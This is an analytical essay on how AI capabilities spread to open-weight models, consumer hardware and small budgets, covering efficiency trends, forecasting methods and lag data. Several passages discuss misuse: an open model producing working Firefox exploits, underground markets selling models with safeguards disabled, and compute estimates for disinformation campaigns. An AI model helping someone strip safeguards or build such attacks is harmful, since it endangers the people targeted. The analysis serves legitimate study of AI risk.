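Kimi K2 Thinking has a trillion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot launches open-source ‘Kimi K2 Thinking’ AI with a trillion parameters* (2025). Other companies are also building models this large. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* reports that the largest Chinese models before Kimi K3 were DeepSeek V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, with 1.6 trillion parameters each, and that MiniMax was developing one with 2.7 trillion. Tunguz (2026) lists Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model at 2.4 trillion.

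The memory needed to run these open models grew sevenfold in the two years from Llama 3.1 405B to Kimi K3, while the memory on the top gaming card grew from 24 to 32 GB. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 shortened the open-weight lag for companies with servers, but it didn't change what someone with one gaming card could do.

How much later the ability reaches that card depends on how quickly small models improve. If developers had to shrink the best open model at the densing law's rate, the wait for a 40-billion-parameter version would be

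3.5 × log₂(total parameters / 40 billion) months

That gives a consumer-hardware lag of 14 months for DeepSeek-R1 and 21 months for Kimi K3. The growth in open models would have added seven months to this lag without changing the open-weight lag.

On general benchmarks, this forecast has been much too slow. It gives a 27-billion-parameter model nearly 17 months to match GLM-5.2, but Qwen3.8 27B came within a point on the Intelligence Index after two months. Developers can start on a small model before they finish a large one, and they can use the same data and training methods for both. Alibaba released its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 about a week before the 27-billion version. The lags are more likely to differ for abilities that need a large model, such as recalling rare facts, for which Li found almost no improvement at a fixed model size. The CritPt scores suggest that hard physics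 may be another such ability.

Capabilities can also move to smaller machines without any saving in energy per token. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) compares Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, with the newer Qwen3.6-27B, which uses all 27 billion. The newer model scores higher on some coding tests, but the older one still does better on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. The ability measured by those coding tests moved from a server to a gaming card even though the computation per token rose by about 60%. The move was possible because the memory requirement fell 15-fold, a change that someone tracking only energy per token would have missed.

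### Running a model that doesn't fit

A person can run a model larger than the card's memory by keeping some of it in the computer's main memory or on its drive, a method called offloading. The computer then reads those parameters more slowly. Ordinary desktop memory, like that in Tom's Hardware's test machine, can supply about 83 GB per second, around a twentieth of the RTX 5090's rate. A fast solid-state drive can supply about 7 GB per second.

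Mixture-of-experts models suit offloading because the computer reads only the active parameters for each token. GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion of its 744 billion, or 20 GB at four bits, and Kimi K3 uses 104 billion, or 52 GB. If the computer read all of them from one place, the highest possible speeds in tokens per second would be:

| Model | Graphics card memory, if it fitted | Main memory | Solid-state drive |
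|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 105 | 5 | 0.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 90 | 4 | 0.35 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | 1.6 | 0.13 |

Keeping the most frequently used parts of the model on the graphics card can raise these speeds, and servers with more memory channels read data faster. But a computer needs 372 GB of main memory to hold GLM-5.2 at four bits, and Tom's Hardware's desktop had 64 GB.

At 1.6 tokens a second, Kimi K3 would take almost four and a half hours to write an answer as long as Willison's pelican, or more than two days if it had to read its weights from a drive. A desktop drawing 300 watts for four and a half hours uses about 1.35 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 14 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Neither energy nor money is a serious obstacle for a patient user with one important question, but the delay is probably a serious obstacle for an agent that has to take hundreds of steps.

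Two tests have shown that the method works with very large models. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, July 2026) reported that the Colibrì project had run a 1.5-terabyte model with only 25 GB of main memory, but slowly. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* ("Running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090", December 2026) described a test in which Axel Labs ran a 748-billion-parameter model using one gaming graphics card and a large amount of main memory.

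Edge0 (2026) makes the bolder claim that its own model, Edge0-145B, runs on a laptop at over 80 tokens a second with a peak of 29 GB of memory. At four bits each, 145 billion parameters would take 72.5 GB. To fit in 29 GB, the model must either use at most 1.6 bits per parameter or keep many of its parameters on the drive. Either is possible, but the first usually reduces accuracy and the second usually reduces speed, so the claim needs independent testing.

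### Forecasts for local models

Osman forecast in mid-2026 that a single RTX 5090 would run a future, smaller model matching GLM-5.2's abilities in about 18 months, or late 2027, and called this conservative. The densing law gives a similar date, because going from GLM-5.2's 744 billion parameters to 40 billion takes 4.2 halvings, or about 15 months.

Qwen3.8 27B had almost fulfilled the forecast more than a year early on the August 2026 Intelligence Index, but it was far from doing so on CritPt. Osman didn't say which test should decide this, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the forecast has come true. A useful forecast would specify the tests, the graphics card, the precision and a minimum speed.

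In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder expects a model that runs in an ordinary laptop's 16 GB of memory to match Claude Fable 5 on benchmarks by early 2029. This date is conservative because he assumes that laptops will not improve. He thinks equal performance in real work will probably take another 6 to 12 months.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check Pateder's date of early 2029 against the densing law, because Fable 5's size is secret. That date is about 31 months after the model's release, enough time under the law for the number of parameters needed to match Fable 5 to halve nearly nine times. If the laptop can hold a model of about 22 billion parameters, the law would give the same date for a Fable 5 of around 10 trillion parameters, and an earlier one if Fable 5 is smaller.

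For now, forecasts of better models may matter more than forecasts of better home hardware. In August 2026, ailocal's *The Hardware Stood Still* predicted that consumer machines would not exceed 128 GB of memory before the end of the year, and that progress would come from software, better models and people linking several machines. Kimi K3 would need eleven 128 GB machines just to hold its parameters.

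Memory is also expensive. Epoch put the price of an RTX 5090 at under $2,500 in August 2025. Osman reported the following year that the RTX 3090, a 24 GB card from 2020, was selling for more than its original list price. Old computer parts normally lose value, so this suggests demand for cards with a lot of memory exceeded supply.

High memory prices probably delay the spread of most abilities by months, not years. If the price of memory doubles, a fixed budget buys half as much, and the largest model that fits is half the size. At the densing law's rate, models of that size match the larger one after three and a half months. For abilities that depend on rare facts, a smaller model may never match the larger one, in which case the buyer has to wait for cheaper memory.

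## Who gains when capability gets cheaper

Efficiency gains help everyone who trains or runs models, including the companies that are already ahead. Someone with a small budget can therefore get an ability that only a few companies had a year earlier and still be just as far behind those companies. How much that gap matters depends on the task and on whether one copy of the model is enough to do it.

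### Two effects of one improvement

Pilz, Heim and Brown divide the result of cheaper training into two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their model, a developer spends i dollars on computation, chips determine how much computation that buys, and algorithms determine how well the finished model performs:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into computation, f_a converts computation into performance, and both improve over time. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach. For example, training a program to classify photographs in the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance.

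In a hypothetical example, every tenfold increase in effective computation adds ten points to a model's score, and a dangerous ability appears at 70 points. Three developers keep their budgets fixed while training becomes ten times more efficient.

| Training budget | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 80 | 90 |
| $1 million | 60 | 70 |
| $10,000 | 40 | 50 |

The middle developer now has the dangerous ability, but is still 20 points behind the leader. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for algorithms alone, the middle developer gets the ability after about 15 months and the smallest developer after almost four years.

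In practice, leaders increase their budgets over time. The paper reports that training cost about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. If the leader in the example triples its spending while efficiency improves tenfold, it scores almost 95 and its lead grows to 25 points. Leaders also keep some of their algorithms secret, and some design their own chips, so their efficiency may improve more than tenfold over the same period.

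A ceiling on useful performance has the opposite effect. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget hardly helps. If points above 85 added nothing useful in the example, the leader's useful lead over the middle developer would fall to 15 points after the first tenfold gain and to 5 after the second. But in a contest such as financial trading, whoever has a tiny lead can still win most of the money.

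### The case for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small budgets will eventually buy nearly the same performance as large ones even without a ceiling that anyone has reached. "Meek" models are those that a developer trains or runs on a small, fixed budget. The argument depends on diminishing returns. A model's loss, or prediction error, falls as its training computation C grows, but ever more slowly:

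loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of computation removes the final 1.7, because human text is partly unpredictable.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer who always spends $1,000 with a leader who starts at $1,000 and increases spending 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The formula then gives these results:

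| Years after the start | Leader's budget | Loss with $1,000 | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3.3 | about $70,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 10 | about $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

The leader's advantage in loss over the small developer is largest after 3.3 years. By year ten, that advantage has more than halved, even though the leader spends about 340,000 times as much.

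Measured in time, however, the small developer falls further behind. At 3.3 years, its model is as good as the leader's was 1.6 years earlier, and at ten years it is as good as the leader's was 4.8 years earlier. For each year's new frontier abilities, the wait on a fixed budget grows by

log(3.57) / log(1.4 × 2.8) ≈ 0.93 years

So under the same assumptions, scores converge but the lag gets longer. A forecast of when an ability will spread needs the lag, and by that measure models with small compute budgets do not catch up.

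The outlook is better for people who only want to run models. Gundlach and colleagues consider a user who can pay one cent per million tokens while the price of inference falls ninefold every year, the slowest rate in Epoch AI's 2025 price study, so the user can run a model nine times larger each year. If developers scale data in proportion to size, training that model takes 81 times as much computation each year. The leader's training computation grows only fivefold a year, so the user soon reaches the largest model available.

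This result holds even if prices fall much more slowly, since the user gains on the leader as long as the price of inference falls by a factor of more than √5 (about 2.2) each year. The 5- to 10-fold fall that *The Price of Progress* found for the best-value models is fast enough, but Zhu's 1.7-fold fall for the whole market is not. The user also needs someone to sell or publish the larger model, or distil it into a cheaper one, which efficiency doesn't guarantee.

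### What the evidence says about convergence

In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found some support for their argument. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved close to the best models at any price. A comparison by parameter count was inconclusive, with a gap that looked constant or even growing. They expected the gap for 7-billion-parameter models to peak around 2027, but the widest gap in their data was in 2023 and 2024.

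Scores on MMLU-Pro may also have converged because they can't rise above 100%. Newer results show the same problem. Qwen3.8 27B is close to Kimi K3 on GPQA Diamond, where both score at least 90%, but far behind on CritPt, where neither reaches 25%.

The fairly steady open-weight lag of several months is weak evidence for the argument about training, because Moonshot and Z.ai, though poorer than OpenAI, don't train on a fixed $1,000 and can increase their spending too. If algorithmic progress mainly helps large training runs, as the comparison with LSTMs suggested, assuming an equal 2.8-fold gain for everyone overstates how much the small developer gains.

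Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the argument applies to reinforcement learning. Their loss formula describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. A model that learns by attempting new problems can acquire skills that the text doesn't contain, and more computation lets its developer set more problems. This is a serious gap in the argument because reinforcement learning produced many of the recent advances in reasoning and agents.

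### The choice of measure

A year later, the same MIT group concluded that no general answer exists. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) call a measure "meek" if the leader's advantage on it eventually shrinks to zero even though the leader's computation grows at a faster exponential rate, and "mighty" if some advantage remains. Every measure with an upper limit is meek, as long as more computation never lowers the score. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the already extremely slow log(log(C)), where C is the amount of computation.

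Two measures of the same skill can fall on opposite sides of this line. Suppose a task consists of separate steps and a model fails each step with probability ε. The number of steps it can complete half the time is

n = log(0.5) / log(1 − ε)

In a hypothetical comparison, both models improve, but the frontier model improves faster:

| | Error per step | Success on a 10-step task | Steps completed half the time |
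|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, now | 10% | 35% | 7 |
| Frontier model, now | 5% | 60% | 14 |
| Small model, later | 1% | 90% | 69 |
| Frontier model, later | 0.1% | 99% | 693 |

The frontier model's lead shrinks from 25 points to 9 for users who need only ten-step tasks, but for users with long, unsupervised projects, its advantage in task length grows from twofold to tenfold.

In chess, a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so a larger computer no longer has an advantage against humans, though it may still beat a program running on a smaller one.

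Fogelson and colleagues apply the distinction to dangerous abilities. Some harms require only that a model pass a fixed threshold, such as reliably reproducing a known software flaw or guiding a novice through a key step in making a weapon. Small developers will eventually pass such a threshold if shared progress continues. Other quantities may have no useful limit, so more computation may keep helping attackers. These include how many targets an attacker can reach, how fast an attack runs and how well it adapts to active defenders.

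The mathematics describes the long run, and the gap on even a meek measure can widen for years first. It also assumes that at least some progress in chips and algorithms reaches everyone. It is better for identifying which abilities will spread than for predicting when.

### One copy or thousands

Cheaper inference multiplies the number of tasks each user can afford by the same factor. If a task costs $10, a budget of $1,000 pays for 100 tasks and a budget of $1 million pays for 100,000. If the cost falls to $1, the same budgets pay for 1,000 and 1 million. Both users can run ten times as many tasks as before, but the larger one can still run a thousand times as many as the smaller.

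For a single problem, that extra capacity soon stops being useful. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, each attempt costs $10, and attempts succeed or fail independently. Ninety attempts cost $900 and give a 99% chance of at least one success. Spending $900,000 on the same problem would add at most one percentage point, while spending it on a thousand similar problems would solve about 990 of them. Real attempts aren't fully independent, but returns still diminish much sooner on one problem than across many.

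A small budget is enough when a few good results provide most of the value. A programmer may need one bug fixed, a patient one careful explanation of a test result, and a thief one way into a particular company. Designing a pathogen might also take little computation, though making it would still require a laboratory.

Other uses need a large and continuous supply of computation. A government that wants to read everyone's messages must process new ones every day. A software company that wants to check all its code must recheck it as it changes, and a defender may have to watch thousands of machines while an attacker concentrates on one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* suggests that companies with large amounts of inference computation could still use it for defence after losing their lead in model quality, by running more or faster copies of their models.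 They might also run many automated researchers to improve chips and algorithms, which would widen their lead again.

Someone with more hardware can make many attempts much sooner. AISI allowed each attempt on its simulated company network 100 million tokens. An RTX 5090 running Qwen3.8 27B generates at most about 105 tokens a second for one user. If the model writes a tenth of the 100 million tokens and reads the rest, the writing alone would take 26 hours per attempt, or about three years for a thousand attempts in sequence. Batching would shorten this as far as the card's memory allowed. Someone with a thousand cards could finish all thousand attempts in little more than a day.

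Large operators get more from each chip, because they can batch requests from many users. A small user can rent part of a data centre and share that advantage, but must compete for chips when they are scarce. A company that already has thousands of chips and a power connection can keep its agents running while others wait or pay more.

### Attackers with small budgets

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) estimated how much computation several kinds of harmful campaign would need. Puri listed the text, images and audio an attacker would have to generate, based on past cases including automated accounts that posted about Brexit and an email scam that cost a company millions of dollars. Puri then measured the computation for each kind of output on an Nvidia V100, an old data-centre chip, and ran repeated simulations that varied uncertain quantities, such as the length of a post or the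 resolution of a fake image.

Ten V100s exceeded the upper estimate for every campaign, and Puri puts their price on eBay at only thousands of dollars. A rough calculation supports the result for text. The Brexit campaign that Puri used as a model had about 50,000 to 100,000 posts. At 50 tokens each, 100,000 posts take 5 million tokens, which one RTX 5090 could generate in about 13 hours with Qwen3.8 27B. The original accounts posted on that scale before ChatGPT existed, so the cost of writing can't have been the main obstacle. A language model could vary the posts more and answer people individually, but the attacker would still need to keep the platform from closing the accounts and get readers' attention.

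Puri's simulations assume models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that such models can carry out the campaigns. Some evidence suggests that they can do parts of the work. In one experiment that Puri cites, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were about as politically persuasive as many larger ones. Small models have also improved a lot since Puri collected the data, when the best average score on the leaderboard was 52%. Puri agrees that scale directly increases the harm from uses such as drone swarms and mass surveillance.

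Hacking is a harder test of what a small budget can buy. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent releases of Firefox. Epoch AI puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per release, which many individuals could afford. If the price fell 13-fold in a year, Roodman's average rate for benchmark scores, it would drop to about $77. The $1,000 covers only computation, so an attacker would also need whatever skill the researchers used to set up the experiment.

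Criminals have begun to use such models. According to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), researchers saw three barriers to this use starting to weaken in July: restricted access, high costs and criminals' lack of reason to change methods that already worked. Underground markets were also selling custom models and closed models with their safeguards disabled.

In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency said attackers' costs had fallen largely because of freely available hacking software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The software directs a model through an attack, searching exhaustively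 and learning from failed attempts.

This is good evidence that cheap models have reached real attackers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of cost. The hacking software spread over the same period, and attackers who buy from illegal resellers may be using closed models. Martin gives no count of attacks, so the size of the rise is unclear. The NCSC found that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. The tools did make attacks faster, cheaper and easier to repeat. So attackers with little money were gaining scale as well as access, though the attacks were noisy and ordinary security measures could have prevented nearly all of them.

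### Everyone else

Far more people want cheap models for ordinary work than for crime. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading them. Total downloads grew sixfold, from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026.

| Developer's headquarters | Downloads by March 2026 | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
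| China | 1.15 billion | 11.9-fold |
| United States | 723 million | 4.1-fold |
| Europe | 163 million | 2.5-fold |

The regions are those of the developers, so the table doesn't show where the users live. A student in Kenya who downloads Alibaba's Qwen counts towards China.

About three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, such a model needs less than 5 GB for its weights, which many laptops can hold. This suggests the models people can run at home matter more to most users than the largest open models. But automated software tests download small models repeatedly, and one download by a hosting company can serve millions of people, so the figures may exaggerate the role of small models.

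OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to companies that host models. DeepSeek, known for very large models, had the biggest share of open-model use there in January 2026, at 31%. Many people who can't run a large model themselves evidently use one on somebody else's server. Lambert and Brand also found that Chinese models' share of this traffic rose from 3% to over 70% in 14 months, so users switch quickly when a better or cheaper open model appears.

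For someone with internet access and a way to pay, the price of a model is often no longer the main obstacle to using it. At GPT-5.6 Luna's price, $4 buys about 10,000 answers to difficult science questions. The remaining costs fall much more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues expect access to strong models to become as common as owning a computer, but many people don't own one. An RTX 5090 graphics card costs $2,500, which is ten months' income for someone who earns $250 a month.

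A slow connection is another obstacle, although a local model works offline once downloaded. At 5 megabits per second, the 17 GB version of Qwen3.8 27B takes about seven and a half hours to download, and Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes would take 26 days. A user who pays for data by the gigabyte may not be able to afford either download.

Skills and local data can matter even more. A clinic that wants help with diagnosis needs staff who can recognise a wrong answer, and records that show whether the model works for its patients and in their language. A large hospital can hire specialists to test and adapt the same free model. If the clinic can't do the same, a tenfold fall in the cost of inference may save it a few dollars but change little about its care.

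## Does efficiency forecast the spread, or only accompany it?

If falling costs predict when an ability will reach a clinic, a student or a criminal, we should be able to use them to estimate a date. That date depends on how far the cost has to fall and how fast it is falling, and different estimates of either number can shift it by years.

### The date that the claim implies

If a task costs C today and its cost falls by a factor g each year, it costs C / g^t after t years. Setting this equal to a budget of B gives the waiting time

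t = ln(C / B) / ln(g)

If the task costs 20 times the budget, the wait is 2.7 years when costs fall threefold a year and 1.3 years when they fall tenfold. The published rates cover a much wider range:

| Yearly fall (g) | What falls at about this rate | Wait if C/B is 20 | Extra wait if C/B is really 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Energy per operation on leading chips | 8.9 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.7 | Token prices across all models on sale | 5.6 years | 1.3 years |
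| 3 | Inference cost, from better algorithms alone | 2.7 years | 8 months |
| 10 | Price of a benchmark run, high estimate | 1.3 years | 4 months |
| 75 | Price just after a model first reaches a score | 8 months | 2 months |

Even a single careful estimate is imprecise. *The Price of Progress* puts the yearly fall on GPQA Diamond between 2.4- and 11.5-fold with 90% confidence, so a twentyfold fall could take between 1.2 and 3.4 years. That 2.2-year range is longer than most estimates of the open-weight lag.

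### Three stages of spread

A leading indicator has to change before the outcome does, keep a stable relation to it, and predict it better than a simple baseline. How well efficiency meets these conditions depends on the stage of the spread.

| Stage | Main requirement | Does efficiency move first? | Is the relation stable? | Does it beat a simple baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider access | Price per task | Probably, but outsiders rarely see it | Only while margins are steady | Untested |
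| Open weights | Training, and a decision to publish | Not in any available data | No | Untested, but unlikely |
| Consumer hardware | Memory, or power on a phone | Sometimes | No for energy, somewhat better for memory | No, in one rough comparison |

The formula fits provider access best, because money is usually the main obstacle there. A provider can't sell below cost forever, so a lasting fall in price should follow a fall in cost. But only the provider knows its cost. Outsiders see the price, which also changes when the provider adjusts its margin or when chips are scarce. Money also can't buy access to a model that its provider restricts, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected defenders.

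Inference efficiency affects the release of open weights only indirectly. It makes reinforcement learning cheaper, because the model generates many attempts at each problem during training, but someone must still pay for that training and choose to publish the weights. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* points out that when a leading developer releases its weights, others avoid the cost of training, so a capability can spread long before anyone with a small budget could have reproduced it.

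Zhipu AI's progress provides a rough check of the formula. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax combined. If Zhipu had to wait for the cost of training to fall tenfold, it would need 15 months if costs fell sixfold a year, 10 months at 16-fold and 7 months at 60-fold. Its GLM-5.2 matched closed models on narrow hacking tasks after four months, sooner than the formula predicts even at the fastest of these rates. However, total spending is a crude stand-in for the cost of one model, and Zhipu's budget was probably growing, which would shorten the wait.

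Energy efficiency can be a misleading predictor of whether capabilities will spread to consumer hardware. Some coding abilities moved from a server-sized Qwen model to one that fits on a gaming card, even though the computation per token rose.

The claim is strongest for phones, because power limits what they can run. Qwen3.8 27B needs about 36 watts to write 20 tokens a second, and a phone might spare 5, so the energy per token has to fall about sevenfold. Chips improving by 40% a year would take almost six years to deliver that. If developers can shrink the model at the densing law's rate of 11-fold a year, and energy falls in proportion, the wait is about ten months. Efficiency helps determine when this capability reaches phones, but most of the gain has to come from the model and very little from the chip.

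### Steady chips and changing lags

The main argument against efficiency as a predictor is that chips' energy efficiency has risen fairly steadily, while the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones has narrowed on some measures and widened on others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed since January 2025. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around that month and has grown since. A steady rise in efficiency can't explain why the lag would change direction, or why it would shrink on one set of tests and grow on another.

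The effect of chips is also too small. Epoch AI estimates that their energy efficiency rises by 40% a year, which is only 12% over a four-month lag. Better chips could therefore make an ability affordable for open developers in that time only if they could almost afford it already, and the leading companies can buy the new chips too.

Hardware progress has been somewhat uneven, with a jump in performance per dollar when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But this doesn't show that efficiency forecasts the spread of capabilities, because the open-model lag reported in *How far behind are open models?* grew while hardware was improving fastest.

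The true lag may also have hardly changed, and the indices may disagree only because they use different tests. A steady rise in efficiency would then fit the data but add nothing to a forecast, because it would give the same answer as assuming the lag stays the same.

A better defence of the claim is that we should measure the efficiency of models instead of chips. Model efficiency is much less even, so it might match the changes in the lag. In *The Price of Progress*, prices fell far faster for models that scored high on GPQA Diamond than for those that scored low. New designs can also change which models are competitive. Among open-weight models in the study, the dense ones, which use all their parameters for every token, levelled off at a score of around 60%. Mixture-of-experts models scored higher and offered the best value across much of the moderate-to-high cost range. The MIT team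 warns that these models are also newer and may owe part of their advantage to better data or training.

Whole systems are also improving faster than chips. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Counting only the chips' operations would miss the remaining factor of about 1.8.

Model-level efficiency probably explains much of how abilities spread, but that doesn't mean it can forecast the spread. DeepSeek-R1 greatly increased the ability a given amount of money could buy, and the same open-weight release spread that ability, so the jump in efficiency came on the same day as the event it was supposed to predict.

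Efficiency gains can forecast the spread only if they appear somewhere else before they reach open-weight models. Closed companies' small, cheap models are an obvious place to look, because they reach scores that used to need a large model. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, GPT-5 mini has an ECI of 145.6, but an open-weight Qwen3 model that scores 145.8 had come out two weeks earlier. GPT-5.4 mini, at 148.7, came out three weeks before the open-weight GLM-5.1, at 149.9. Two pairs with wide margins of error don't prove much, but they suggest three weeks' notice at best. The blogger solresol, in a set of forecasts published in July 2026, likewise puts cheap closed models a month or two behind open-weight ones.

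### When the spread moves the price

Prices are also a flawed predictor because an open release can cause them to fall. Once anyone can host a model as good as a closed one, the closed provider has to lower its price or offer something else that customers value. If it cuts its price, the cut comes after the capability has spread, and a forecaster who looks only at the two trends may mistake the effect for the cause.

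There is good evidence of this competition. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a study of one marketplace in which the shares of open and closed models rose and fell with their relative prices and capabilities. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that American firms are moving work to Chinese models to save money. It cites one developer's estimate that AI help with an hour of programming costs roughly $10 with a top American model and under 50 cents with DeepSeek. The paper concludes that the pressure falls mainly on the models, and less on the services that companies build around them. Margins on the models are therefore the most likely to shrink.

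The timing of one price cut fits this explanation. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% three days later. OpenAI may have planned the cut earlier for other reasons, so the timing is only suggestive. *The Price of Progress* offers a broader case, in which prices fell suddenly for mid-scoring closed models but not for open ones. The MIT team attributes that fall to competition.

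Causation can also run in both directions. An open release may force a price cut, and the lower price may then bring the ability to people who could not have hosted the model. Price could therefore predict open weights poorly but still help predict how many people will use an ability afterwards.

Energy data could in principle separate the two effects, because a provider that cuts its margin doesn't change how much electricity an answer takes. But for most models, the first independent measurement comes after the open release it would have to predict.

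### Assuming that the last lag will repeat

The simplest rival forecast uses no efficiency data and assumes the next lag will equal the last one. It has done fairly well. In Raschka's figures, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed frontier on release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days. Using each lag to predict the next gives errors of 59, 35 and 31 days, or about six weeks on average. This comparison skips other open models released in between, so it is only a rough guide.

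The efficiency formula would find it hard to be accurate to within six weeks. If costs fall 13-fold a year, they fall by about a quarter in six weeks. Even with a perfect estimate of g, a forecaster would therefore have to know the ratio of cost to budget to within about a third. Published estimates of g differ by far more than a third.

Models that run on consumer hardware allow a rough comparison of the two methods. Epoch AI found a lag of 6.3 months on the Intelligence Index in 2025, which would have predicted Qwen3.8 27B's lag behind GPT-5.4 to within a month. The densing law would have predicted a lag of about 20 months for a model of that size. The densing law's forecast was much less accurate here, but this is one case on one index, and the small model was still far behind on research-level physics.

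Forecasts for hacking show how a good baseline can be misapplied. solresol gave four to eight months as the usual lag for open-weight models. Counted from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026, that points to August to December, which was accurate, since GLM-5.3 had strong hacking abilities about five months after the announcement. But solresol assumed that ordinary frontier models would need until the end of 2026 to catch up with Mythos, and added the four to eight months to that date. The resulting forecast of April to August 2027 was at least half a year too late. Adding the lags assumes that open developers must wait for other frontier models to catch up first, which they don't have to do.

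Predicting a constant lag can also produce large errors. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but the gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months. A constant forecast of seven months would therefore have been wrong by as much as seven months. This baseline also can't anticipate changes, such as a company no longer publishing its weights. An efficiency measure could be useful by predicting those departures from the average, even if it did no better in ordinary months.

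### The missing test

No published study appears to have used data the forecaster hadn't already seen to test whether inference efficiency predicts the spread of AI capabilities. In the nearest test, Ho and colleagues asked what a simple trend would have predicted for frontier progress from September 2024, just as reasoning models were arriving, and found that it would have slightly underestimated that progress. This shows that capability trends can hold through a change of method, but the test didn't address when other developers will catch up.

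Research on older technologies offers a model for the missing test. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took the costs of 53 technologies, pretended not to know the later data and forecast each cost from its past. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes by a steady amount each year plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, their model implies a typical forecast error of about

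K × √(τ + τ² / m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes in the data. For a forecast two years ahead, the typical error is 2K with two years of history and about 1.5K with twenty. AI prices have a short history, so a smooth trend line gives a false sense of how well anyone knows g.

Farmer and Lafond expected that extra information, such as how much of a product companies had made, would improve forecasts based on time alone. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared Moore's law, in which costs fall with time, with Wright's law, in which they fall with total past production. Wright's law did only slightly better, and the two usually made similar errors in the same direction. When production grows at a steady rate, knowing it adds little to knowing the date. The same is likely true of chip efficiency, so its long correlation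 with the spread of AI is weak evidence that it helps to forecast that spread.

A similar test could be run for AI. *How far behind are open models?* provides public data and code for about 110 completed lags, mostly at score thresholds five percentage points apart. For each threshold, a researcher would go back to the day a closed model first crossed it and make two forecasts of the lag, using only what was known then. The first would be the typical lag among those completed by that date. The second would also use the recent fall in the price of comparable scores. Efficiency would count as a predictor if the second forecast had smaller errors across later thresholds.

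The test must include thresholds that no open model has crossed, because dropping them would remove the longest waits. One model often crosses several thresholds at once, so 110 lags amount to far fewer independent cases. The first model to cross a threshold may also have been lucky on that benchmark. Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones, which gives closed developers more chances to be lucky and makes the lags look longer than they are. Running the test on energy instead of price would require companies to disclose how much energy their closed models used.

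### Personal computers

Computing became more efficient for decades as it moved from mainframes to desktops and laptops, and people often cite this as a precedent. In *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time*, Koomey (2010) collected performance and power data for computers going back to 1946. Computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.6 years up to 2009, and every 1.5 years for personal computers. A straight line on a logarithmic scale explained 98% of the variation.

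For portable machines, efficiency and spread are directly linked. Koomey said in MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011) that the battery needed for a fixed amount of computing halves every year and a half. At that rate, a task that needs a battery 20 times too heavy to carry becomes portable after about six and a half years.

The trend is much less helpful for dating the arrival of the personal computer. At Koomey's average rate, efficiency rose nearly 300,000-fold between 1946 and 1975, before home computers became common, but the trend doesn't show when people would start to buy them. Desktop computers plug into the wall, so their price mattered more than their electricity use. Price and efficiency improved together because smaller transistors are faster, cheaper and more efficient. Koomey calls improvements in performance and efficiency "inextricably linked", which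 is a good reason to expect them to move together but gives little reason to treat one as an early sign of the other.

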